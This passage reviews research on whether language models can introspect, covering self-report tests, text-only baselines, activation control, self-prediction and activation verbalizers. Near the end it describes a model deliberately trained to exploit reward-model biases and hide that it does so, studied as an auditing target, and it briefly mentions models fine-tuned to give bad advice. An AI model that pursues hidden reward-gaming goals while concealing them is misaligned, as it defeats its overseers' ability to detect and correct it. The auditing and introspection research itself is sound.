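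Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues sorted the scores into low, middle and high, showed each model 30 labelled questions and asked it to label the rest. Gemma 3 27B was right on 42% to 48% of the factual questions and Llama-3.3-70B on 46% to 54%, compared with 33% for guessing among three equally common labels. On a harder task with ambiguous pronouns, Gemma was right on 39% to 43% and Llama did no better than chance. They took the successes as evidence that models can monitor and report their own beliefs.

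Even if the prompt contains no cues, it is hard to call this monitoring, because the belief dominance scores came from earlier runs in which the model wrote out its reasoning. In the labelling test it writes only a digit, so the activations it is supposed to be monitoring don't exist when it makes its report. At best, it is predicting how it would react to the question, which could still draw on private information but isn't a report of a current state.

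### What a classifier can do with the words

Singh and colleagues tested whether the words alone were enough to predict both kinds of label. They used input embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up for its tokens before the first layer. A token has the same embedding in every sentence, so embeddings show which words a text contains but not how the model processed them.

Singh's team averaged each sentence's embeddings, which discards word order, and trained linear probes on the averages to predict the principal-component labels. The probes were trained on 100 to 400 sentences and were at least as accurate as the model given the same number of examples. With the larger Llama-3.1-70B, they predicted the labels for the first component almost perfectly.

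For belief dominance, a probe received the embeddings of only two names, such as "Infiniti QX" and "Fiat". It didn't see the question, the false claim or the source of the claim. It still did better than the models:

| Model | Dominance of | Model's accuracy | Probe's accuracy | Model, equal classes | Probe, equal classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | True answer | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
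| Llama 70B | False answer | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 27B | True answer | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 27B | False answer | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

Singh's team suspects that the probe picks up how common the names are. Models tend to recall facts about common names better, and a name's frequency also affects how easily a false claim sways them. The last two columns show results on a test set with equal numbers of low, middle and high labels. Llama's best result falls from 0.54 to 0.39 there, so much of its apparent success depended on some labels being more common than others.

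The probe had an advantage because it was trained on about 450 questions, while the model was given only 30. The comparison therefore shows that the names contain the information, but not that a simple classifier could have found it from 30 examples. I think this difference matters less than it first seems to, because a language model has already learned which names are common and so has less left to learn.

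Singh's team randomly reassigned the good and bad ratings before training the probe that defines the morality direction. Every sentence still falls somewhere along the resulting direction, so a model that could read its activations in that direction could still label the sentences. But the labels no longer go with anything the sentences are about. The models' accuracy fell almost to the score they would get by always choosing the more common label.

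### What a matching baseline leaves open

The probes show that the models didn't need privileged access to their activations to answer, but don't rule out that they used it. Singh and colleagues accept this and say that another version of these tests might still require such access.

A baseline and a model can also reach the same accuracy by different methods. Suppose each labels 70 out of 100 sentences correctly. If they rely on the same cues, they should mostly fail on the same 30. But suppose the model is right on 49 of the baseline's 70 successes and on 21 of its 30 failures. The two then agree on 58 sentences and are both right on 49 of those. The baseline's labels are therefore right 84% of the time when the model agrees with them, compared with 70% overall, so the model must be using some information that the baseline isn't.

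That extra information need not be private, because it could be in the text where a weak baseline can't find it. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) gives an example from a type of model that passes text through the same layers several times. The task was to predict whether the model's answer would be right, from the prompt and the first 48 tokens of the response. Given one right and one wrong answer, a probe on the activations ranked the right one higher about 76% of the time. A baseline using a few surface features of the text scored 51.5%, but a simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 64%, and a language model trained to read the same text did better still. Across questions, the activations didn't outperform every text-based predictor, though they still helped to separate two answers to the same question.

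Since a perfect baseline always exists in principle, researchers need a rule for how strong a baseline should be. Song and colleagues provide one by limiting the outsider's computing power. A linear probe on embeddings needs far less computation than a run through a 70-billion-parameter model, so its success counts against the model under their definition. The probes that Ashuach and colleagues trained on a second model's activations are a more demanding comparison, because the second model can interpret the question about as well as the first. Researchers face the same choice of baseline when testing verbalizers, which are language models that describe activations in words.

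### Directions that no introspector could read

A defender of Ji-An's team could object that the test with shuffled ratings is unfair. Each activation vector in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, and a random direction captures on average only 1/4096 of the variation. Training a probe on shuffled ratings doesn't produce a completely random direction, but it doesn't favor directions that the model uses either. People can often tell that they are anxious without being able to tell whether a particular neuron is firing. A model might likewise be able to monitor its confidence and still fail this test.

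Ji-An's team would also predict this failure, since they think models can report only a small set of directions. They compare this with experiments on brains, in which subjects more easily learn to produce patterns that fit the brain's usual activity. Animals and people can learn to control single neurons, but the training typically takes hours or days, during which connections in the brain change. A model that learns from examples in a prompt can't change its connections this way, because its parameters stay fixed.

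The objection is partly right. The shuffled ratings are good evidence against a general ability to read activations in any direction, because each label was a simple function of the activations and the models still failed. But they are weak evidence against a narrower ability. A model with limited introspection could plausibly read directions that have a clear meaning or a lot of variation, but the words in the prompt also predict those directions well. Limited introspection and reading the prompt therefore both predict success on those directions and failure on arbitrary ones. A better test would use a direction that such a model could plausibly read but that the words don't predict.

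Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also tried concept injection, adding activations that encoded the false answer while the model read the question. Gemma then labelled the false answer's dominance "high" on 47% of factual questions, up from 17%, so the labels depend on the activations. But Singh and colleagues point out that a model judging by the names would respond in the same way, since the added activations interfere with how it processes those names. This would be a first-order process, like labelling a film review. Singh's team used misleading prompts to test the separate question of whether models can recognise such a change as a change.

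### Changing the activations without changing the sentence

Ji-An's team also asked models to control their activations. After seeing labelled examples, a model had to imitate one of the labels, either by writing a new sentence or with a sentence the experimenters supplied. The models succeeded to some extent in both versions, though the effect was much smaller when they couldn't choose the words. A model that writes about helping a stranger will have "moral" activations without needing any access to them. *In-Context Neurofeedback*, by Koshiro Aoki and colleagues, argues that supplying the sentence doesn't fully solve this problem. The examples still reveal what the label means, so the model may prepare to write something kind, and its activations may reflect that plan even after the experimenters replace the text.

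Aoki's team removed the examples. They told the model it was playing a game in which it had to maximise a score but could only repeat one given sentence. After each of 50 turns, the model received only a score from 0 to 100. The score came from a probe for sentiment, moral acceptability or truth. If p is the probe's estimated probability that the sentence is, say, positive, the score was 100p in one condition and 100 − 100p in another. A third condition used random scores. A model that could control the relevant activations should have raised p in the first condition and lowered it in the second.

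For sentiment at the middle layer, p instead rose over the session in all three conditions, including the one with random scores. The researchers compared the two rewarded conditions across four models, three datasets and five layers, using both the probe's reading and the model's own judgement of the sentence, which gave 120 comparisons. In 45 of these, the difference was statistically significant and in the right direction, but it was always small, at less than half a standard deviation for the probe's reading. Sentiment accounted for 24 of the 45, and a single model, Qwen3-8B, accounted for 19. When the researchers told the models that the score came from a probe on their activations, the number of significant results fell to 38.

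Even some of the 45 successes may not involve any control by the model. If a sentence already seems positive, the model receives high scores in the condition that rewards positivity and low scores in the opposite condition. A long run of high scores might make the conversation seem more positive. This is speculative, but it would fit the concentration of successes in sentiment. The failures are also hard to interpret. Aoki's team says the failures don't rule out an ability to control activations.

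Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, dealt with part of this problem by keeping the score the same and reversing the instruction. They told a model either to raise or to lower the score, and compared each case with sessions that showed random scores:

control = (real − random when told to raise) − (real − random when told to lower)

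Any effect of the real scores that is the same under both instructions cancels out. The team used 42 scores, most designed to be hard to guess from the words. Twelve used directions in the part of the activations that a separate program couldn't reconstruct from the sentence. These are close to the kind of direction a better reporting test would need.

When the models could write their own sentences, Gemma-4-31B moved its scores by 24 points in the instructed direction over 20 turns, and Qwen3.5-27B moved its scores by 11. These are large effects, since 98% of ordinary sentences fall within a 100-point range. But Baldelli and colleagues also had each model write sentences to move the scores of other models, whose activations it could not access. Gemma and Qwen did about as well at this, so they had probably learned from the feedback which sentences worked.

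The team then inserted a fixed sentence as the model's reply on every turn. Seven of the ten models showed no control over the score. For the other three, Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B, the score differed by up to 2 points between the instructions to raise and to lower it. The effect is tiny, but word choice can't explain it, because the models didn't write the sentence. Baldelli's team doesn't call it introspection, and a model could perhaps change how it processes a sentence without being able to report the change. None of the ten models had more than about 32 billion parameters. Larger models might show a stronger effect, since control generally increased with model size in Ji-An's experiments.

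## Does a model predict itself better than an equally informed outsider?

A classifier that is given only the words of a prompt is a weak outsider, because it can't reason about why someone would act in a certain way. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson compared people's accounts of themselves with the guesses of other people, who are much stronger outsiders.

In one experiment, subjects memorised pairs of words and then answered questions that seemed unrelated. Those who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. The subjects said which words they thought had influenced their answers, and people who hadn't taken part guessed which words would influence them. The outsiders' guesses closely matched the subjects' explanations but were unrelated to which words had changed the answers.

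Nisbett and Wilson concluded that subjects and outsiders relied on the same everyday theories about what influences people. The mistakes the two groups shared are better evidence for this than equal accuracy would be. But both groups did very badly, so the experiment doesn't show what happens on questions that subjects can answer.

The comparison tests privileged access only if the outsider has all the public information that the subject has. This is hard to arrange with people, but with language models, researchers can train an outsider on thousands of examples of the subject's behaviour and see whether the subject still predicts itself better.

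### Training a model to predict its own answers

Most later work on this question responds to an experiment first released in 2024. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 70B questions about what they would say. For one question, a model had to imagine continuing the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji" and give the second letter of the country it would add, without first writing the country's name. If the model would really have added Togo, the correct reply was "o". For other questions, it had to say whether its answer would be an even number, or whether it would choose the option that made more money.

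Without training, the models did about as well as someone who always guessed the most common reply. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and fine-tuned other models on the same examples. They tested all of them on kinds of task that the training had left out:

| Model whose answers were predicted | Accuracy predicting itself | Outsider | Outsider's accuracy |
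|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | GPT-4o | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | Llama 70B | 36.6% |

Llama predicted its own behavior better than GPT-4o predicted Llama's, and general ability can't explain the difference because GPT-4o was the more capable model. Training GPT-4o on more examples didn't close the gap either, as its accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. GPT-4 also had an advantage in predicting itself, but GPT-3.5's was only 0.8 percentage points.

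The models also learned how likely their different answers were, although their training examples showed only the most likely one. For example, if a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict a 70% chance that the second letter of its answer will be "a". On a task with lists of animals, training Llama on its own behavior cut the average error in these probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7, while training an outsider on Llama's behavior cut it only to 21.3.

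Binder and colleagues also took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This changed its answers to other prompts too, but included no more training in self-prediction. On prompts where its answer had changed, its predictions matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7%. If it had only memorised a description of its earlier behaviour, its predictions should have matched the old answers more often. The test didn't compare the model with an outsider, and the researchers call it indirect evidence.

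They suspect that the models simulate themselves. If asked for the second letter of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", a model might internally compute "Fuji", then extract the "u". This would explain why the models failed on questions about longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. The name presumably depends on many words that they haven't yet produced. The training also didn't consistently improve performance on tests of self-knowledge that were less similar to the training tasks, such as coordinating with copies of themselves.

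Simulation is a rather thin kind of introspection. If someone asks how you would answer the question "What is the capital of France?", you think of Paris and report it. You only need to answer the question, not observe your own mind. Belinda Li's definition of privileged access excludes simulation.

### The advantage of being similar to yourself

An outsider can also do worse because it is a different model. Suppose Llama learned to favor short words from its training text. This would affect both its answers and its predictions of those answers, so the two would tend to match even if the predictions didn't draw on its internal states. GPT-4o, which was trained on different text, would lack this habit and predict Llama's answers less accurately. A fairer comparison would use a near-copy of Llama with the same habits but no access to Llama's activations.

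Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) designed the test in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* to address this problem. They compared 21 open models, ranging from 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, without training them to predict themselves. Some were nearly identical, differing only in the random numbers from which their training started.

Grammar suited the test because researchers can measure what a model has learned about it without asking. Take two sentences that differ by one word, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". The model's direct preference is

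D = log P(first sentence) − log P(second sentence)

where P is the probability that the model gives to the whole sentence. The researchers also asked in words which sentence was better English, with the replies "1" and "2". The stated preference M is the corresponding difference between the log probabilities of the two replies, averaged over both orders of the sentences.

If model A consults its own knowledge, its stated preferences should fit its own direct preferences better than those of a similar model B. In simplified form, the analysis was

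r(M of A, D of B) = a + b × r(D of A, D of B) + c × (1 if A and B are the same model, otherwise 0)

where r is a correlation across sentence pairs. The second term allows for similarity, so c measures any extra advantage from being the same model. Introspection predicts that c is above zero.

Song, Mahowald and Hu found no such advantage. The models judged grammar well both when asked and when measured by the probabilities they gave to sentences, but the preferences found by the two methods were only weakly related, with correlations never above 0.25 even within one model. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a near-copy. After the researchers accounted for how similar the models were, the match within a model was a little worse than expected. They got the same result when models chose the next word of a text, including nonsense sentences and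 random strings of words, which have no correct continuation that could make the models agree.

This is good evidence that these models' answers about grammar don't reveal their own probabilities any better than those of similar models. It is weaker evidence against Binder's result, because Binder's models also did badly until they were trained on the task. A near-copy is also a very hard outsider to beat. If both models' reports drew on their own states, the reports would be nearly the same, and each would seem to describe the other model too. Only sentences on which the two models differ can show whether a report fits its own model better, and only one model family included near-copies. But other models in the same family differ more, and in that comparison too, a model's statements fit its own probabilities no better than the other models' did.

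Lindsey accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict other models, and attributes this to each model's access to the abstractions it has learned. He calls this kind of prediction self-modelling rather than introspection.

### Self-knowledge left behind by training

A model that beats an outsider might be reading a state, simulating an answer or recalling something that training stored in its parameters. Each source should fail in different places:

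| Source of the advantage | What the model uses | Where it should fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a current state | Activations it has already computed | Answers it hasn't computed yet |
| Simulating an answer | The process that would produce the answer | Long outputs, and habits spread over many prompts |
| Stored self-knowledge | Facts or tendencies in its parameters | Changes in behaviour that leave the stored self-description as it was |

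Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave models new preferences and asked them to report them. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini learned to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary agents. One was Macbeth, who was shopping for a condo. Every option had five attributes, such as ceiling height, and each agent preferred the option with the higher score

w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅

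where a₁ to a₅ are the attributes and the weights w₁ to w₅ are random numbers between −100 and 100. The models saw 50 choices by each agent but never the weights. The researchers then estimated the weights that the models were using from their new choices, and in separate conversations asked the models to state them. The stated weights had a correlation of 0.54 with the estimated ones for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The original models, without the training on choices, managed only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about condos couldn't explain the reports.

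Practice at reporting the weights for half the agents raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. It also raised GPT-4o's correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for preferences that the researchers hadn't instilled, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would like. This result is harder to interpret because common sense about Jean Valjean could help an outsider too.

The models couldn't have worked out the weights from choices in the conversation, because it contained none. But an outsider with the 50 training choices could have estimated the weights using the researchers' statistical method. The reports therefore wouldn't count as introspection under Binder's definition, which excludes facts that follow from the training data. Plunkett and colleagues say they didn't test whether the models introspect. Learning to choose like Macbeth may also have taught the models to describe Macbeth's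 tastes without drawing on the process that makes the choices.

Something similar may explain an experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues, in which models trained to write insecure code described their code as insecure. Song, Mahowald and Hu suggest that the models' original training text already linked insecure code with descriptions of it as insecure. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) mentions a follow-up in which models sometimes kept this self-knowledge when the training had adjusted only a bias vector, a fixed addition to their activations. One fixed addition could plausibly change how a model behaves and, separately, how it describes itself.

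Stored knowledge matters most for questions about habits, because a habit isn't contained in any single run through a model's layers. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer when a user objected. They then correlated these predictions with the rates they measured across many situations. The average correlation was 0.04 when the models saw only a description of the situation and 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. It was 0.28 when the same models were asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves.

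The average of other models' predictions about themselves did better still, at 0.35, though averaging several predictions cancels some of their errors. A fairer comparison uses one model's predictions, which had a correlation of 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with that of other models. Frontier models did no better at describing themselves than smaller ones, although the results don't rule out a modest improvement.

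When all models behave alike, a model can't know much that is specific to itself. Models were nearly alike in which exam subjects they found hard. They differed much more in how a person's demographic group affected their decisions, but predictions scored 0.26 whether the question asked about "you" or about AI agents in general. The one consistent effect of asking about "you" was that models predicted less harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general.

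Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models improved at the kind of self-prediction they had practised, but the training also changed their behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it. Training on single prompts did not improve predictions about habits, nor did training on habits improve predictions about single prompts. This fits the difference between simulation and stored knowledge. A model can compute one short answer and report on it, but it has to learn how often it does something across hundreds of situations as a separate fact.

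### When another model gives the explanation

Researchers have also compared explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had models make decisions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explain them. Other models then predicted what the first would say about a similar patient, with and without its explanation. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

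gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A model's own explanations gave gains of 30% to 36%, depending on the model family. When the researchers replaced them with explanations from models in other families that had made the same decision, the gains were 28% to 33%. The model's own explanations were better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Some of this advantage could come from reasoning that a model wrote before it answered, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't write such reasoning, still had an advantage of 1.7 points.

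The outsiders in this test had less information than Binder's, because they explained their own decisions and had no training on the behaviour of the model they replaced. Two doctors can have different reasons for agreeing that a patient is ill, and each doctor's reasons will be a better guide to that doctor's next diagnosis than the other's would be. The small advantage may therefore come from the similarity that worried Song, Mahowald and Hu.

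In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Belinda Li and colleagues trained the outsiders. A model could learn to describe its own internal features, and the effects of changes to its activations or input, better than other models could, including more capable ones. But outsiders did better the more they resembled the model they were describing.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found that models predicted their own behaviour no better than an outsider trained on the same examples. Their questions came from odd behaviour in ordinary use. Gemma 3 27B, for example, misread a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 attempts, apparently because its inputs were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake once in 30 attempts. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether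 such edits would change a model's behaviour. Each was trained on the examples about itself and, in a separate run, on those about the other.

Karvonen and colleagues note that earlier results with hints planted in prompts were mixed. Karvonen's result may differ from Binder's because of the task. To simulate the effect of an edit, a model would have to work out a whole new response without writing it, which Binder's models couldn't do either. Both of Karvonen's models were also small, and larger ones might simulate more.

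### Training a model to report a computation it has just done

None of these experiments asked a model to report a specific state it had just been in. Geiping (2026) trained models to do this in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*. Proprioception is how you know where your arm is when your eyes are closed. Geiping argues that it is easier to study than introspection because an observer can check the answer.

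The main example uses a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and sends each token to a few of them. The model had 32 experts per layer, and Geiping asked it questions such as which expert ranked highest in layer 17 for the word "cat". The text doesn't show the ranking, but a program can record it.

The correct answers used in training came from the same forward pass on which the model was learning. Training changes the model, so an answer recorded earlier may describe a choice the model no longer makes. The model can't read a state it isn't in, so out-of-date answers would reward it only for guessing from the text.

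Geiping compared the model with a lookup table that gave the most frequent answer for the same word and layer. The last column shows the model's accuracy on questions the table got wrong:

| What the model had to report | Lookup table | Trained model | Trained model where the table failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top expert for a word | 19.0% | 62.8% | 44.7% |
| Its likeliest next word, other than the one that followed | 14.1% | 67.9% | 67.9% |
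| The top expert's share of the weight | 5.6% | 8.4% | 11.8% |
| The probability of the next word at a middle layer | 76.5% | 78.1% | Not given |

A model trained only on the first question reached 70.5%, and 62.5% where the table failed. In the bottom row, the model did barely better than the table.

The table is still a weak substitute for an informed outsider because it ignores the rest of the sentence. Another language model could probably guess many of the most likely next words, and might learn to predict the experts from context. To find out how much of the accuracy depends on privileged access, researchers would have to train such a model on the same answers, as Binder's team did.

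Rounding provides a stricter test, the only natural one that couldn't be passed by reading the text. When two experts are almost tied, tiny differences in arithmetic can change which one wins, depending on whether the computer processes a text alone or in a batch. The text is the same either way, so an outsider who has only the text can't tell which expert won. Geiping found that the model usually named one of the two tied experts but was effectively guessing between them. The difference may be too small for the model to detect.

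Geiping also overrode the models' choice of expert. The models' reports stayed well above chance after most changes, but not when the replacement was a completely random expert. The models may have detected some of the changes, or just named experts that were plausible for the word. The failure with random experts favours the second explanation, although a random expert also disrupts the processing the model needs to answer.

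## Do descriptions of another model's activations need those activations?

Geiping trained models to report on their own computations. Researchers can also copy the activations of one model, the target, into a second model, the verbalizer, and ask it to describe them. A good verbalizer could reveal things about the target that it can't or won't report itself. But the target's activations contain much of the text it has just read, so the verbalizer could give a correct description by working out what that text was and answering from the text and its own knowledge.

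### Reading activations with a second model

Patchscopes and SelfIE, two methods from 2024, insert a single activation vector into the verbalizer's prompt, much as Steinmetz Yalon's team did to measure belief dominance. For example, if the target has processed a phrase about the New Zealand fifty-cent coin, the researchers take the target's activation vector at the last token and put it in place of "x" in "The official currency of x". The verbalizer then continues the sentence. A verbalizer that is a copy of the target needs no extra training.

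In Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), the verbalizer receives a question and one layer's activations for every token in the text. Alexander Pan and colleagues, who developed LIT, fine-tuned the verbalizer on questions about conversations. For example, the target might be instructed to behave like a pirate, and the verbalizer would learn to describe the target's tone from its activations.

### A copy that sees only the text

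Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, compared both methods with a model that had no access to the activations. (The first author is Millicent Li, not the Belinda Li who compared models' explanations of themselves.) They used fact questions from earlier tests of verbalizers. The target read a phrase that mentioned, say, a country, and the verbalizer had to name the country's currency. Other questions asked for an athlete's sport or the company that made a product. The target and the verbalizer were copies of the same model, either Llama-3.1-8B or Ministral-8B. The baseline was another copy, which received the original text and the question. The average accuracies over six kinds of question were:

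| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

The figures for Patchscopes are unstable. When Millicent Li's team repeated the Llama test with the runs in sequence instead of in parallel, the average rose to 0.49, which was still below the baseline. LIT beat the baseline on some questions. With Llama, for instance, it named athletes' sports correctly 84% of the time, compared with 76% for the baseline. But an answer counted only if it appeared in the first 20 tokens, and models that haven't been trained to answer briefly often take longer than that to give the answer.

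The baseline had the target's text and an exact copy of its parameters, so it had access to every fact the target could have added. These questions therefore can't show whether a verbalizer gets any information from the activations beyond what is in the text. At most, they can show whether information about the text is still present at a particular layer.

To measure how much of the text the activations preserve, Li and colleagues trained separate models to reconstruct it from activations at layer 15. These models reproduced the text almost word for word when given the activations of every token. With only a single vector, they kept the general shape but lost details, changing "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" to "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". The researchers then gave the reconstructed text to an ordinary copy of Llama and asked it the same fact questions.

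Llama did about as well as LIT on most questions when it was given text reconstructed from all the activations. It scored 82% to LIT's 79% on currencies and 68% to 67% on companies, but did worse on athletes. When the text was reconstructed from one vector, Llama matched or beat Patchscopes on about half of the question types. Patchscopes had an unusual advantage, because the researchers inserted each vector into each of the verbalizer's 32 layers and counted a question as correct if any of the 32 outputs contained the answer. When they used only one layer, Llama with the reconstructed text nearly always did better than Patchscopes.

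A verbalizer could therefore do well on these questions by recovering the prompt and answering it. As with the input-only baselines for self-reports, equal accuracy doesn't prove that it works this way.

### Facts that only the target has learned

Li and colleagues invented 72 people to separate the target's knowledge from the verbalizer's. Each person had a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. They fine-tuned the target on 500 biographies and interviews for each person, then gave it a sentence that revealed only the person's name, such as "My name is Mohammad Aziz". The verbalizer had to supply the person's attributes from the target's activations.

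This dataset, PersonaQA, has three versions. In the first, the attributes suit the names, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. The second shuffles the attributes, so he comes from France and likes skiing. In the third, both names and attributes are fantasy. Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball. With Llama as both target and verbalizer, the accuracy for countries was:

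| Attributes | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suited to the name | 36% | 17% | 72% |
| Shuffled | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| Fantasy | 0% | 0% | 0% |

LIT does twice as well as the baseline in the first row, but this is weak evidence that it reads the target's knowledge, because its accuracy drops sharply when the name no longer indicates the country. Li's team also took the target that had learned the shuffled facts and compared LIT's answers with the original, unshuffled countries. LIT scored 94%, which shows that it was naming the country that suited the person's name, even though the target had learned a different one.

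Patchscopes seemed to do better on shuffled sports and board games, scoring 24% and 27%, but a text-only model given 32 attempts at each question scored 19% on both. The number of well-known sports is small enough that one of 32 guesses will often be right.

On the fantasy facts, both methods scored zero for all six attributes. When prompted directly, the target model could recall between 50% and 92% of the facts, depending on the attribute.

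Li and colleagues then reversed the test. They taught a verbalizer about a larger set of fantasy people and had it describe the activations of an ordinary Llama that had not been trained on them. A faithful verbalizer would have scored zero, because those activations contained no information about these people. LIT scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the attribute, and Patchscopes between 24% and 50%. Some of the correct answers may have been guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but even a guess comes from the verbalizer rather than from the target's activations.

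The wording of the question can also determine the answer. In one example, the target had read about the New Zealand coin. When the question tentatively suggested the forint, the LIT verbalizer correctly answered that the currency was the New Zealand dollar, but when the question firmly stated that it was the shekel, the verbalizer answered that it was "indeed the Shekel".

### How far these failures generalise

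The score of zero on the fantasy facts is only limited evidence against verbalizers, because the target's activations may not have contained much about those facts. A model can have a fact in its parameters without retrieving it every time it processes a name, and the prompt "My name is Gravos Brixuna" contains no question about sport. When Li's team trained linear probes to predict the attributes from the target's activations in the larger fantasy set, the probes were right only 18% to 38% of the time. The verbalizer would also have had to produce "Zephyrball", a word it had never seen, from a vector.

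The shuffled version is fairer because the verbalizer already has information about France and skiing. Even in that version, the activations may not have contained the country. If so, the correct output would have been that the country couldn't be determined, but the verbalizer gave the stereotypical answer almost every time.

The models in these experiments had about eight billion parameters. Most of the tests used question answering, but a few other tasks gave similar results. Ministral mostly failed to describe Llama's activations, which the researchers think may be due to inadequate training. They don't conclude that verbalizers are useless. They suggest testing them on inputs to which the target and the verbalizer would give different answers, and checking whether the verbalizer's answer changes when it receives the target's activations.

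### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalizers on a wider range of tasks. Their training set of about a million examples included Pan's questions about conversations and yes-or-no questions about texts. The oracles also had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the ones whose activations they received. Predicting earlier tokens trains the oracles to do the kind of reconstruction that worried Li's team, so an oracle's success means little unless the answer is missing from the text.

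One test used 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B that had been fine-tuned to play Taboo. Each copy gave hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it, and the word didn't appear in the fine-tuning data either. The oracle had trained only on activations from the original Gemma, so it hadn't learned the secret words. It named the right word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals.

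In another task, the target followed a hidden instruction. The oracle identified it 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of that kind. This is weaker evidence, because the instruction was in the prompt in a standard encoding that a capable reader could decode. Prompting the target to reveal the instruction worked better than the oracle.

The most elegant test used subtraction. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models to give bad advice about a subject such as finance, then ran the original and fine-tuned versions on the same harmless prompt. The oracle received the difference between their activations:

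difference = activations after fine-tuning − activations before

Both versions received the same prompt, so the difference came from fine-tuning. An auditing agent using the oracle's descriptions could usually identify the subject of the bad advice. It did about as well with an existing method, but that method had to be tuned for the task.

Karvonen's team also made a shuffled version of PersonaQA with 100 people. For the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% with an untrained verbalizer to about 14% with the full training. It was 35% with Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracles had never learned the facts about these people, so the improvement suggests that they read something from the targets' activations. But training might also have made them better at guessing popular foods and sports. A stricter control would be to give the oracle the same names with activations from a model that had not learned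 about these people, and check whether its accuracy fell.

The oracles often guess wrong, and they haven't been trained to express uncertainty. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, an oracle could also make an inference that the target didn't. For example, the target's activations might represent several clues that a user is Irish without representing the conclusion itself. The oracle could draw that conclusion from the clues and report it as the target's belief. Its description would then depend on the activations but still be wrong about the target.

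### Descriptions that can be turned back into activations

An oracle needs training questions with known answers, and nobody knows the full meaning of an activation vector. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this problem by training two models together. A verbalizer turns an activation vector h into a short text z, and a reconstructor tries to recover h from z alone. If AR(z) is the reconstructor's output, training minimises the average of

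‖h − AR(z)‖²

The researchers measure success by comparing this error with what they would get by always guessing the average activation:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (reconstruction error / error from guessing the average)

A perfect description would score 1, and one that was no help at all would score 0.

This objective doesn't require readable text, so the researchers first have Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and summarise what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They fine-tune the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, which typically gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for texts that help the reconstructor, and the score rises to between 0.6 and 0.8. So about half of the final score comes from imitating summaries by a model that saw only the text.

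The verbalizer's descriptions became more informative during training, as measured by tests such as identifying a user's occupation from context. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a model given the full text would probably do well on all of these tests. They rely on other evidence to show that the descriptions contain information that isn't in the prompt.

One piece of evidence comes from a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden aim. Other researchers had trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study of biases supposedly shared by the systems that score chatbots' answers, then trained it to exploit those biases and conceal that it was doing so. The verbalizer's descriptions of the model's activations mentioned the biases and sometimes named the study, even when the prompt was only a request for an omelette recipe. The autoencoder's training text contained none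 of the invented documents.

But the verbalizer had started as a copy of the model with the hidden aim, so its parameters already contained knowledge of the study, the same confound that Li's team found in their reverse test. An auditor who only wants to know what a model has learned may not care whether the answer came from its activations or from a copy of its parameters, but the difference matters for the claim that the model was thinking about the study while it wrote the recipe. Some evidence supports that claim. An autoencoder trained on a later layer often mentioned particular biases but didn't mention the scoring systems, and the layer shouldn't have mattered much if the verbalizer's parameters had been the only source.

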